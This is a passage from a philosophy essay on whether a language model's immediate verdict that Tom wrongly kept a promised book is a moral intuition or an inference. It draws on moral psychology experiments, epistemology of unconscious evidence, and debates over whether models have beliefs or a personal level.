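| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum: bare inferential transitions | Depends | Whether the network represents a general principle about promises as well as the facts about Tom, in a sentence-like form, and applies a logical rule to them |
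| Shea's distinction, used as a test for rule-following | Depends | Whether the same procedure would work on other contents, or the network has a direct link from broken promises to wrongness |
| Buckner: lower bound | Depends | Whether the network uses a procedure that generalises to new cases, or recalls a memorised answer |
| Kiefer: literal unconscious inference | Depends, and doubtful for a single pass | Whether the internal patterns have genuine content, and whether the pass makes them cohere with one another |
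| Ludwig and Munroe: no subpersonal inference | No, if only parts of the network are involved | Whether the model as a whole is a subject with beliefs, preferences and concepts, which takes its premises to support the verdict |

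## Human moral intuitions and the processing beneath them

When someone hears about Tom and immediately thinks he acted wrongly, her brain has also done a great deal of processing. It has turned sounds into words and words into a story, worked out that "it" refers to the book, and drawn on what she has learned about promises, all without her noticing. If every process that reached a verdict through many steps over representations were an inference, her verdict would be inferential, and so would every other human intuition.

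This is the parity reply to the layered-computation argument. Anyone who uses that argument against a language model can accept that people have no intuitions in the intuitionist's sense either, but then the argument doesn't distinguish machines from people. If they instead allow that a person's verdict may be non-inferential despite the hidden processing, they need another reason to treat the model differently.

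An example from Väyrynen makes the second option attractive. At a loud rock concert, you hear a friend say "Awesome solo!" and not "Oh, some solo!" because your brain has combined the degraded sound with the movements of her face, the context and your prior knowledge. Your brain has made an inference in a broad sense, but your knowledge of what she said can still rest directly on your hearing her say it. Wodak (2019) argues more generally, in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, that even if a perceptual belief originates in unconscious inferences from complicated premises, nothing follows about what justifies it. You may not know those premises at all, or you may know them less well than you know the conclusion.

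The parity reply removes one reason for denying that a verdict is an intuition, but does not show that any particular verdict is one. It also has little force against philosophers who are willing to say that human moral intuitions are inferences. To answer them, we need to know more about the hidden processing, especially whether some of it consists of beliefs that serve as evidence.

### What people can explain about their verdicts

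Much of the psychological evidence comes from trolley cases. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and colleagues put cases like these to several thousand people over the internet. More than 80 per cent thought it permissible to turn the trolley, but just over 10 per cent thought it permissible to push the man, even though one person dies and five live in both versions.

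John Mikhail, who worked on that study, proposed a computational explanation in *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007). On this account, the mind first turns the story into a structured description of the act by putting the events in order, working out what causes what, and marking the effects as good or bad. It then works out which effects the agent intends, as ends or as means, and which are only side effects. Finally, it applies rules similar to those in law, including prohibitions on intentional killing and on harmful physical contact without consent. Another is the principle of double effect, which, roughly, can permit a harm as a side effect of achieving a greater good but not as the means to it. Hitting the large man with the trolley is the means of saving the five, whereas hitting the man on the side track is a side effect of turning the trolley away from them.

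Mikhail modelled this on linguistics, where speakers recognise ungrammatical sentences without being able to state the rules. Wodak uses the same comparison. You can tell immediately that something is wrong with "this sentence are ungrammatical", but you would probably struggle to state a rule of agreement that also allows "you are my best friend" when "you" is one person. If people can infer from grammatical rules that they can't state, they might infer from moral rules in the same way. Wodak concedes, though, that many people would say we know the sentence is bad by linguistic intuition rather than by inference.

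Mikhail's account shows that a fairly small set of rules could produce the verdicts people give, but not that people believe those rules and reason from them. A mind that had only learned to react more strongly to harm used as a means would give similar verdicts without believing any general principle, so the question of whether such a belief was justified wouldn't arise. Even if the rules do exist in the mind, they might govern how it moves from one thought to another without serving as premises.

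Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people could state the principles that their judgments followed. Participants rated how permissible harmful acts were. The researchers had paired scenarios that differed in one respect: whether someone caused harm by acting or by failing to act, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, or whether it involved physical contact. They then asked people who had judged the two cases in a pair differently to justify the difference.

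Roughly four in five participants adequately justified their judgments when the difference was between acting and failing to act, and about three in five did so when it was physical contact. Only about a third could justify distinguishing harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect, although their judgments had followed that distinction.

If someone can't state a principle even when asked to explain a verdict that fits it, she probably didn't reach the verdict by consciously applying the principle. Being able to state it is weaker evidence that she did, because she might have noticed the relevant difference only when the researchers asked her to compare the cases. The design can't show whether the principle was an unconscious premise, because a person who can't state it might still believe it, or might have no such belief and only a tendency to respond to one kind of harm more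 than another.

Jonathan Haidt's best-known example, from *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), is a more dramatic case of this failure to explain. Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong. They mention the risk of birth defects or emotional harm, and when reminded that the story rules these out, many give up the reason but keep the verdict. Haidt and two colleagues had seen this in interviews with about thirty students, in which the interviewer argued against each justification they offered. The researchers called it moral dumbfounding.

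Haidt concluded that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. Bedke notes that psychologists in this tradition treat some intuitions as emotional responses produced by System 1, but that System 1 probably also produces hunches and impulses in which no proposition seems true. Such hunches and impulses needn't justify anything. So even if Haidt is right about where a moral verdict comes from, whether it is justified is still an open question.

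Dumbfounding is fairly good evidence that a person's judgment didn't depend on the reasons she offered and then abandoned, but much poorer evidence that it didn't depend on any belief. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found that many people didn't believe the story's claim that the siblings' behaviour was harmless. Once the researchers took account of this, almost nobody was dumbfounded. A participant can stop arguing that incest is risky because the interviewer won't accept the argument, but still believe that it is risky and base her judgment on that belief.

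### The burning cat and the proton

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a few moral principles were self-evident. Bedke reports that Sidgwick warned against confusing intuitions with blind impulses, vague sentiments, familiar opinions, and conclusions from rapid, half-conscious processing. Such conclusions have premises, but the thinker reaches them too quickly to notice the premises. Sidgwick wanted a supposedly self-evident proposition to be clear and precise, to survive careful reflection, and to be consistent with other such propositions. He also thought that experts should not generally deny it. An instant answer to a question about Tom, whoever gives it, has not passed any of these tests.

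Gilbert Harman gave the modern debate its standard example of an instant moral judgment. You come round a corner and see some young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. Harman says you don't have to work out that this is wrong, because you can *see* that it is. But he also thought that what you see depends partly on the theory you hold, perhaps unconsciously, as when a physicist "sees" a proton.

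Nicholas Sturgeon used this comparison against intuitionism, and also argued that the way intuitionists apply the autonomy of ethics already commits them to a broad notion of inference. Suppose a friend says, "Tom promised to return the book and he kept it, so he acted wrongly." Taken literally, she has drawn an ethical conclusion from non-ethical facts alone, but we wouldn't normally accuse her of terrible reasoning. We would assume she also relied on some ethical claim about promises, even if she hadn't thought of it and couldn't easily put it into words. Intuitionists make the same assumption when they defend the autonomy of ethics against such examples, so they accept that people can infer from premises they can't state and may not know they accept.

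If intuitionists use this broad notion for the autonomy of ethics, they must use it throughout the standard argument, or the argument equivocates. Foundationalism must then be the claim that all inferential knowledge rests on knowledge that is non-inferential even in the broad sense. But on this notion the verdict on the cat looks like an inference from an unspoken view about cruelty, so intuitionists seem to lose their best examples.

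Väyrynen takes the argument seriously without endorsing it. Much depends on how broad a notion of inference the autonomy of ethics requires. We might doubt a notion so broad that it counts ordinary perceptual beliefs as inferences merely because people form them against a background of theory. Sturgeon concedes that intuitionists' own habits can't ultimately justify a broad notion, and that it has to be justified by its role in a plausible account of knowledge. Väyrynen thought it too early to say whether any broad notion can be justified that way.

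Väyrynen also offered intuitionists a different explanation of the cat and proton examples. Background knowledge makes such judgments more reliable, but not necessarily through inference. Accepting that it is wrong to make animals suffer might train you to see such acts as wrong, much as learning English lets you see what a sentence means. You would then have a disposition, which can't serve as a premise. Väyrynen admitted that this was speculative psychology, but Sturgeon's case that ethical beliefs come from inference wasn't based on experiments either.

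In *Doubts about Moral Perception*, Väyrynen (2017) later argued that examples like the cat probably aren't perceptions of wrongness. He compares Norma, who sees the hoodlums and is instantly revolted, with Alex, who shares her moral views but can't feel empathy and has to figure out that the act is bad. A defender of moral perception would say badness is part of what Norma perceives. Väyrynen thinks it simpler to say she makes an implicit, habitual inference, or some similar transition in thought, from what she sees and what she already believes. On his account, her emotions accompany this transition so closely that the two feel like a single experience.

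His examples suggest that the difference between Norma and Alex may be one of degree. Greg, a wine maker, tastes for particular qualities and judges from them whether a wine is fine, while his friend Michael says he can simply taste the fineness. They have similar training and can tell the same wines apart. Greg is sometimes quick to reach a verdict, and Michael can be slow. It would be odd if Michael had a perceptual ability that Greg lacked.

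Väyrynen also observes that we respond to photographs, descriptions and imagined scenes much as we do to events in front of us, which suggests a general ability rather than a perceptual one. When we doubt a moral impression, we usually look for a morally relevant feature we missed or imagine the situation from another point of view, rather than looking again or measuring as we would with an optical illusion. We would expect this if we were checking a step in our thinking.

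This is a strong case against moral perception but a weaker one against intuitionism. Väyrynen repeatedly says "inference or some other transition", and he allows that the transition might be more like recognising a pattern that one can't describe. He offers no separate argument about what justifies the resulting belief. Also, an intuitionist needn't claim to perceive wrongness. As Wodak points out, you can know that an imagined adult who strikes a child in a car park acted wrongly, although there is no actual wrongness for you to perceive. Intuition explains this easily, because you can have an intuition about a case you are merely thinking about. The verdict on Tom, whom nobody has seen, is also of this kind.

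Moral perception might not help intuitionists much. Cowan (2012) argues in *Intuition, Perception and Emotion* that even if people have perceptual experiences of ethical properties, the beliefs those experiences support will plausibly depend on other beliefs for their justification.

### Three replies on behalf of intuition

Robert Audi replies by distinguishing conclusions of inference from conclusions of reflection. You draw a conclusion of inference from premises you have noted as evidence. You reach a conclusion of reflection by considering something as a whole, as when you read a poem through and find its language artificial without having picked out any line as proof. Someone might consider Tom's promise, his reason for keeping the book and his friend's loss, and find that Tom acted wrongly, without treating any of these as a premise. If so, we would credit them with an unspoken principle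 had they offered an argument, but it isn't obvious that we should when they haven't.

Väyrynen suspects that Audi's distinction matters more to psychology than to epistemology. Suppose Greg and Michael both know that a wine is fine, but only Greg draws that conclusion from qualities he has noted. It would be surprising if they knew it in two fundamentally different ways.

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, accepts that a belief can be inferential without any episode of inferring. For him, a belief is inferential if it is held on the basis of another belief. So when he calls a moral perception direct, he means that it has no premise, however much processing the brain does to produce it. He thinks critics see too many inferences because they confuse processing information with reasoning from propositions. You can see from a man's red face and screaming that he is furious without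 using these as premises. Even if you have premises available, you may not use them, and you can form a belief without inference that you might have inferred on another occasion.

Audi is right that this is possible, and his reply shows why we can't determine whether a judgment is inferential from the amount of processing behind it. But he gives us no easy way to tell a shortcut from an inference made too quickly to notice, which was Sidgwick's problem.

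Michael Huemer argues that intuitions do not, in general, derive from beliefs we already have, because non-moral beliefs alone can't support a moral conclusion (the autonomy of ethics), and people's moral beliefs often fail to explain their intuitions or even conflict with them. A person who believes that we should always save the greater number may still find it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, an intuition her theory can't have produced.

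The experiments weaken this argument. Huemer's point works well for theories that people consciously accept, but Cushman, Young and Hauser found that judgments can follow a principle that most people fail to state. If the person on the footbridge unconsciously believes that harming someone as a means is especially bad, this belief could explain her intuition and conflict with the theory she consciously accepts. Huemer could reasonably answer that nobody has shown that she has such a belief rather than a tendency to react in a certain way, but his conclusion would then depend on psychology.

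In *Perception and Intuition of Evaluative Properties*, Jack Lyons starts from the everyday idea that intuition is "knowing without knowing how you know". More exactly, it is a capacity that delivers judgments automatically, without reasoning that the thinker could introspect. Ordinary perception counts as intuition in this sense, and so do the quick judgments that psychologists assign to System 1. Lyons accepts that perception involves a great deal of inference inside the visual system, so he agrees with the parity reply that hidden processing is compatible with intuition. On his view, a judgment of this kind is justified without support from other beliefs if a reliable and largely self-contained process produced it without taking the person's beliefs as inputs.

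That last condition needs care, because a belief can influence a process without being used as a premise. Suppose a hiker believes, for bad reasons, that the woods are full of snakes. If this makes her mistake sticks for snakes, her perceptual beliefs become less reliable. But it might instead make her better at spotting real snakes, without false alarms. When she then sees a snake, she is justified in believing it is there, even though her belief about the woods is still unjustified. Lyons infers that the belief about the woods isn't part of her evidence. It only prepares her visual system to find snakes, as a vivid fear of them might have done. Similarly, a belief that promises matter might only make someone quicker to notice that Tom broke one.

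Lyons is cautiously optimistic that people have moral intuitions, though perhaps not about wrongness itself. A chair usually looks like a chair to you, not like furniture, but you can easily infer that it is furniture. Similarly, you might intuit that burning the cat is sadistic and infer, almost instantly, that it is wrong. You could make both judgments at about the same time, and they could still have different kinds of justification.

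### Immediate beliefs that rest on evidence

Lyons denies that a judgment counts as an intuition under his definition just because introspection finds no reasoning behind it. *Unconscious Evidence* argues against what he calls the Reidian Criterion, the principle that any psychologically immediate belief is also epistemically non-inferential.

His first counterexample comes from the philosopher Thomas Senor. You look at the sky and think, "What a beautiful sunset!" You can't tell a sunset from a sunrise just by looking, but you know that it is evening. The belief that this is a sunset comes to you at once, without conscious thought about the time of day. Even so, you have it partly because you believe that it is evening, and if you had no justification for believing that, you wouldn't be justified in believing that this is a sunset.

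Lyons's example involves more unconscious reasoning. He has left the top down on his Jeep and gone indoors. He hears a sound on the roof and is immediately alarmed, because the seats are getting wet. He doesn't consciously think that it is raining, that the top is down, or that rain wets the seats of an open car. But the same sound doesn't alarm him when the top is up or he knows that the car is in the garage. And he has good reason to believe that the seats are getting wet only if he has good reason to believe that the top is down.

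Lyons uses two principles to get from these examples to his conclusion. One belief can be part of your evidence for another only if it helps cause you to hold the other, and an unjustified belief can't justify anything else. So if one belief helps produce another, and whether the second is justified depends on whether the first is, the best explanation is that the first is serving as evidence for the second. The beliefs about the time of day and the top of the Jeep meet both conditions.

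A belief isn't inferential merely because its justification depends on the justification of another belief, or merely because something else causally influences it. You wouldn't be justified in believing that there is a chair in front of you if you weren't justified in believing that there is a physical object there. But this doesn't make the belief about the object your evidence for the chair. If anything, the belief about the chair supports the belief about the object. Similarly, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, and this assumption helps determine what you see. You might have excellent reasons to doubt the assumption and still be justified in believing what you see, as long as you don't know that your vision relies on it. Lyons explains the difference between this assumption and the belief that it is evening by saying that the assumption belongs to your visual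 system, whereas the belief is yours.

The same test can count against a strong impression. Suppose you read some job applications and one candidate seems unqualified, though you can't say which features of her application gave you that impression. If the impression comes from an unconscious prejudice about her ethnic group, Lyons thinks the prejudice makes your belief faulty too. A philosopher who held that any seeming gives some justification, whatever produced it, would have to say that your belief is justified to begin with.

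An immediate verdict on Tom could be like the belief about the Jeep. The person may already believe that breaking promises is wrong, and this belief may produce the verdict and give it whatever justification it has, without coming to mind. Or she may respond to the details of what Tom did, with her general belief playing only the role that the hiker's belief about snakes plays. Both would feel the same to her, since she would not notice any reasoning in either case. Lyons thinks introspection is a poor guide here and that we would learn more by studying the processes that produce such judgments.

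## Whether a language model has a personal level

Lyons can attribute the assumption that light comes from above to your visual system rather than to you, because you have beliefs of your own to contrast it with. If a transformer as a whole had beliefs, the processing behind its "Yes" might be related to them as the workings of your visual system are related to yours, and we could learn nothing about the model's reasons from its number of layers. If the model has no beliefs, we can't draw that contrast.

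The comparison with people therefore supports the claim that a model's moral verdicts are non-inferential only if the model has something like a personal level. Philosophers distinguish the personal from the subpersonal in several ways, and what would count as personal in a model can depend on which distinction is used.

### Explaining a person and explaining her parts

Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels of explanation in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), with pain as his example. If someone snatches her hand from a stove, we can explain this at the personal level, in terms of what people feel and do, by saying that it hurt. We can also explain it at the subpersonal level, without mentioning pain, by tracing the impulses from her fingers through her nervous system to the muscles of her arm.

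From the 1950s, psychologists increasingly described parts of the mind in words that normally apply to people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a working-memory model in which one component rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates the two. Critics objected that only people rehearse things, and that putting a small decision-maker inside a person doesn't explain how she makes decisions. The standard reply, which Drayson (2012) sets out in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, is that each component can do something simpler than the person does, and its own components something simpler still, until we reach parts we can describe without any mental words.

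Drayson thinks the distinction between personal and subpersonal is between two kinds of explanation. We can explain why a window broke when it did by citing the stone that hit it, or why glass shatters as it does by describing its molecules. Everyday psychology gives the first kind, by citing what someone thought and wanted before she acted. Subpersonal psychology gives the second kind, by breaking an ability down into the abilities of the person's parts.

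Drayson warns against assuming that two kinds of explanation must involve two kinds of state. Many philosophers think that a belief is a kind of computational state. If they are right, "she believes it is raining" and a description of the computation can describe the same state. Equating the subpersonal with the unconscious is also a mistake, since a Freudian who explains a person's behaviour by an unconscious wish is still explaining it by what *the person* wishes. Some philosophers hold that personal explanations give reasons while subpersonal ones give only causes, but they need a further argument for this.

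Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, agrees that the distinction concerns how we describe and explain things, but doesn't think it matches Drayson's two kinds of explanation. For example, Paul can identify flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and knows what bats look like. This explanation is at the personal level, even though it explains an ability rather than an event. Dänzer proposes that a claim is at the personal level if anyone who understands it can see that it is about someone's mental states or intentional actions, and at the subpersonal level if anyone who understands it can see that it is about someone's parts or internal organisation. Philosophers may eventually conclude that Paul's beliefs are facts about his internal organisation, but you can understand "Paul believes that snow is white" without knowing that. By the same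 test, "Paul is in such-and-such a neural state" is subpersonal, even though Paul is the subject of the sentence.

If a model can count as a person in the relevant sense, "the model thinks that Tom acted wrongly" is a personal-level claim. "An attention head carried information from 'promised' to the end of the prompt" and "the model has a certain pattern of activation" are subpersonal claims. The Open Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers understand a person as a rational, reflective agent whom we can hold responsible, which seems to exclude infants, other animals and machines. Most cognitive scientists use "person" to mean only an individual or a cognitive system, and are willing to say that an AI system is competent in a language.

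Sorting claims in this way exposes a gap in the layered-computation argument. "Many steps over intermediate representations" describes how the network works inside, whereas "the model inferred that Tom acted wrongly" describes something the model did. Someone who identifies beliefs with computational states might be able to close the gap, but they would have to say which of the representations are the model's beliefs, and counting layers doesn't help with that. Sorting the claims also doesn't show that any of them are true, since, as Dänzer points out, a claim can be about Pegasus although Pegasus doesn't exist.

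The speed of the verdict doesn't make it subpersonal either, since someone who instantly thinks that Tom acted wrongly still thinks it. Some theorists attribute slow, reflective thinking to the person and fast, intuitive thinking to her parts. But according to the Open Encyclopedia, theories of fast and slow thinking normally describe two kinds of subpersonal process, either of which can explain a judgement that belongs to the person.

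### Information that most of the mind can't use

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) distinguished kinds of psychological states rather than kinds of explanations. Some states help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves, and Stich called them *subdoxastic*, which means "below belief". Drayson thinks philosophers often mean these states when they write about "subpersonal states".

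One of Stich's examples comes from the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but if Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of the rest or behind it. The viewers believed that some dots looked nearer than others but couldn't say why. Their visual systems had presumably registered the mismatch between the images, but the viewers had no belief about it. In another experiment, E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched photograph more attractive but generally couldn't find any difference between the two.

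Stich thinks that beliefs have two features that these states lack. People can normally become conscious of what they believe and say it when asked. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose that your brain stores a certain grammatical rule, which you use without knowing it, and that you come to believe that if this is a rule of your language, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though a linguist who believes in the rule probably will. The stored rule leads to judgements about sentences and little else.

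Stich's first feature is hard to apply to a model, because nobody knows whether models are conscious of anything. If a belief must be something its owner can become conscious of, a model without consciousness has only subdoxastic states, whatever it can do. But we can still ask what a model can report and how widely it can use a piece of information.

Suppose that, as the network processes the story about Tom, some pattern of activity carries the information that he broke a promise. If a single circuit uses this information to raise the score of "Yes", and nothing else in the network can use it, the pattern is like the state that registers the mismatch between the dots. Now suppose the user adds that in Tom's village anyone who breaks a promise must wear a red hat, and the model answers that Tom must wear one. The model has then used the information in an inference unrelated to its verdict.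 If it could also report that Tom broke a promise, and take this into account when advising his friend about lending him another book, the information would look much more like a belief. Information in written reasoning is automatically available for other uses to some extent, because the model can draw on any sentence it has written in whatever it writes next.

These tests could mislead us in two ways. First, asking about something may create the belief. Stich thinks that Hess's participants might notice the difference in the pupils if asked, but would then be forming a new belief rather than reporting one they already had. A model that correctly answers "Did Tom break a promise?" may similarly work this out only when asked, so its answer wouldn't show that it already believed this when it gave its verdict.

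The other problem is that a mind can hold the same information twice. Stich's linguist believes the grammatical rule and also stores it the way every other speaker does, and she may use only this second version when she judges a sentence. Similarly, a model might be able to write a good essay on why people should keep their promises, yet judge Tom's case through a narrow circuit that plays no part in writing the essay.

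Stich also disagreed with Gilbert Harman about inference, and his view suggests a different reply to the layered-computation argument. Harman thought that perception involves inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina and that we infer only from beliefs, so he was prepared to say that we believe these stimulations. Stich found inference at such depths plausible, but preferred to give up the principle that only beliefs can take part in it. If he is right, the process that leads to the model's "Yes" could include many inferences without using any of the model's beliefs as premises. The verdict could then be the product of inference and still be epistemically non-inferential, because that depends only on whether other *beliefs* serve as evidence for it. Stich was writing about psychology, though, and didn't claim that subdoxastic premises need no justification, although Lyons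 defends a claim of that kind.

### Whose assumption it is

Lyons holds that an assumption is part of your evidence for a judgement only if it helps cause the judgement and is *yours*, rather than belonging to something inside you. For example, his toddler daughter's visual system assumes that neighbouring points on the retina probably correspond to points at about the same distance from her. She doesn't assume this herself, and she lacks the concepts to do so.

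Lyons's main clue to whether an assumption belongs to you or only to a part of you, such as your visual system, is how it responds to conflict. You can believe that the light in a room comes from below while your visual system assumes it comes from above, and neither assumption disturbs the other. When two of your own beliefs plainly conflict, you usually feel some tension. You may give one up, look for more evidence or invent an excuse, and at least one of the beliefs becomes less justified. Lyons therefore suggests collecting a person's beliefs by starting with a conscious one, adding any others that "don't like to conflict" with it, then adding those that don't like to conflict with the new ones, and so on. He admits that the phrase is a placeholder, because we don't yet fully understand how beliefs resist conflict.

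Lyons argues that only the agent's own states can be evidence. He relies on the fact that good reasons to doubt what your visual system assumes needn't make you any less justified in believing what you see. Someone might reply that these assumptions are like experiences, which many philosophers think can justify beliefs without being justified or unjustified themselves. Lyons answers that you can lose the justification an experience gives you. If you learn that everything in a room looks red whatever its colour, a ball's red look is no longer a reason to think it is red. Your beliefs don't generally cancel the contribution of your visual system's assumptions in this way, so he concludes that those assumptions aren't evidence of any kind.

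We could try the conflict test on a model. Suppose a user persuades it that promises made under threat don't count, and then mentions that Tom made his promise under threat. If the model withdraws its verdict, or tries to explain why the verdict still stands, that is some evidence that the assumption behind the verdict belongs to the same body of beliefs as the claims it has just accepted. Lyons would then count the assumption as the model's own. If the assumption helped to produce the verdict, and the verdict's justification depended on it, the verdict would be inferential. But if the model accepted everything the user said and still answered "Yes" without addressing the conflict, the assumption would be behaving like the one about light.

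An intuitionist would hardly want this second outcome, since the model would be failing to respond to a good reason to revise its verdict. People who know about the Müller-Lyer illusion still see unequal lines but stop believing that the lines are unequal. Similarly, for the verdict to be a justified intuition, the model would need to be able to give it up for good reasons, even if the process that made the act seem wrong continued.

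According to Lyons, a neural network represents what is in front of it by temporary patterns of activity and stores its long-term assumptions in its weights. Typically, no separate group of weights encodes any one assumption, and all the weights affect everything the network does. Other systems therefore can't easily tell what the network assumes, and can't change its assumptions just by supplying new information. Lyons concludes that assumptions stored this way are subpersonal. If we applied this directly to a transformer, everything it learned about promises in training would be subpersonal. No standing moral belief could then be evidence for its "Yes", and every such model's verdict would be non-inferential.

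That conclusion is too quick. Lyons is describing a network inside a person, and the person's other beliefs have little influence on it. If the network is the whole system, it isn't clear what it could be isolated from. He also says that people's beliefs are presumably encoded in the connections between neurons, so being stored in connections can't by itself make an assumption subpersonal. Isolation is what matters, and a language model seems less isolated than a visual system. It can put much of what it has learned into words, and a sentence in the prompt can change its answers without changing its weights. How the system acquired the assumption may also matter, since Lyons thinks that visual systems and people learn in different ways.

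In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, Chalmers (2025) thinks that a neural network would encode standing beliefs in its weights and the attitudes active at a given moment in its activations. Standing beliefs are those you hold even when you are asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. On this view, a belief that promises matter could be in the weights and still belong to the model.

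Lyons's test also picks out beliefs that have nothing to do with morality. If Tom is a real person, someone who judges that he acted wrongly relies on the user's report that he made a promise and kept the book. If she had no reason to trust the report, her judgement would be unjustified. Her judgement therefore rests on her belief in the report, and a model's judgement would too if the model believed the report. An intuitionist can avoid this result by saying that the intuition is about the case as the user describes it. Someone judging the described case only has to *suppose* that Tom made the promise, so it doesn't matter whether the user is telling the truth.

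### Whether a model has beliefs at all

Lyons's procedure for collecting an agent's beliefs starts with a conscious belief, so we can't apply it to a model that has none. Even if we drop the requirement of consciousness, we still need some reason to think the model believes anything.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give the most generous answer. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. They then argue that one mental feature is good evidence of others. If something reliably gives correct answers about a subject, it knows things about that subject and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, though parts of its mind may be very unlike ours.

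Cappelen and Dever reach this conclusion while accepting that something could behave like a person and have no mental states. They think a model's answers are strong evidence of understanding, just as finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand is strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though he might not be. They aren't persuaded by the objection that a model is "just autocomplete", which they compare to saying that a van Gogh painting is just pigment and oil because it is made of them.

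Cappelen and Dever are right that being autocomplete doesn't rule out having beliefs. But a model's fluent answers are weaker evidence of belief than a person's would be, because developers trained the model on text by people who do understand and believe things. We might still find other evidence that a model has beliefs.

Even if we accept the whole argument, it shows only that models can reason, not whether this one reached its verdict on Tom by reasoning. Cappelen and Dever doubt that we could always find out by looking inside the model. They imagine a speaker who produces sentences using rough shortcuts, which are occasionally corrected by a separate part of her brain that contains the rules of grammar. They say she is following the rules even when that part is inactive, and that a community could do the correcting instead. By the same reasoning, a model might follow a moral principle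 that it doesn't represent anywhere, because people had corrected its answers to fit that principle. But a principle that exists only in the community couldn't be part of the model's evidence by Lyons's standard, which requires the model itself to have a belief that helps cause the verdict.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They note that nearly every theory explains belief and desire in terms of internal representations, dispositions to act, or both. So they ask whether language models have robust representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They think a model with both has beliefs and desires, but they leave room for debate about whether models have the kind that goes into making complex plans.

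The second requirement is a reason not to put much weight on a single "Yes". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if the belief were true. Suppose a language model runs a lending library and wants its books back. If it believes that Tom wrongly kept a book, we would expect it to treat his next request differently, perhaps by asking for a deposit. If it said "Yes" when asked whether Tom acted wrongly, but never treated him any differently, this would count against its having the belief. *AI Wellbeing* reports that almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers suggest that language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act, can have both. Some theories also require a disposition to have conscious experiences, which is harder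 for a machine to satisfy.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes a similar case. It counts any representation of how things are as a belief, and any representation of a goal, or ranking of possible goals, as a desire. On these definitions, there are good reasons to think that many AI systems have both. The essay also answers the worry that a model only learns to predict text. Training rewards good predictions, and accurate beliefs may help a model make them, so it could acquire beliefs as a by-product.

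The problem with such undemanding definitions is that they may apply even to a thermostat, which can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and aim for 70. Chalmers accepts this, but doesn't say that a thermostat has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. He calls its states *generalised propositional attitudes*, a wider category meant to cover anything that plays a similar role, whether or not the system has a mind.

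Chalmers still requires more than the presence of a concept. The concepts of killing and of humans could be active both in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to. We also need to know the system's attitude, because it might represent that a war has broken out as a fact, a goal or a supposition. In Tom's case, finding that the concept of breaking a promise was active wouldn't show that the model believed he had broken one, since the concept might be active because the user had said that Tom didn't break his promise.

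### Who the beliefs would belong to

A popular model uses the same weights in many conversations at once, and it may condemn Tom in some and defend him in others. If we credited all these verdicts to one subject, it would be contradicting itself. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers holds that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a particular conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware. He says this entity has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On this view, each verdict on Tom belongs to the entity in that conversation, so two conversations can contain opposite verdicts without either entity contradicting itself.

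In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova doubts that a language model is a subject. The paper criticises a "lightweight" account of introspection, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets it use this information to control its behaviour. Zakharova objects that this account leaves out the subject. Introspection gives you knowledge of *your own* mind, so a system that monitors its states isn't introspecting if those states don't belong to anyone.

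One reason for doubt is that the model processes each step of a conversation separately, and different data centres may handle different steps. Zakharova sees no evidence of the kind of psychological continuity that a person has. The impression of a single speaker could come from the model's playing a character, and a character's introspective remarks don't show that anyone is introspecting. A novelist can fill a fictional character's diary with insight into the character's feelings, but the character doesn't exist. In Tom's case, if the act seems wrong to anyone, it is unclear whether it seems wrong to the network or to a character the network is simulating.

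Zakharova also argues that a model can be wrong about whose states it is describing. When you notice that you are in pain, you can't be right that someone is in pain but wrong that it is you. A model's reports about itself, however, may rest on text that would support the same conclusion about another system. In one experiment by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, a model had to estimate the temperature setting the software was using to sample its words. Zakharova suggests that it may have inferred the answer from text it had already written, which anyone reading the same text could have done.

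These are better arguments against introspection than against belief. Introspection takes time, and it may well require a subject who lasts through the process. It is less clear that a subject has to last long to make one judgement about Tom. Toddlers and animals also seem to have beliefs without knowing much about their own minds. Chalmers could add that a conversation has some continuity, because the earlier text keeps shaping what comes next wherever the computation happens. But this is much less continuity than a person has, and we don't know how much a believer needs.

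### Whether people have a personal level

In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert denies that even people have a personal level. He lists twelve features that philosophers have associated with personal-level states, such as being conscious, belonging to the whole person, being the beliefs and desires of everyday psychology, and standing in rational relations to one another. He objects that a list of differences isn't enough to establish two levels. Statues and train cars differ in many ways, but there is no statue level of reality and no train-car level.

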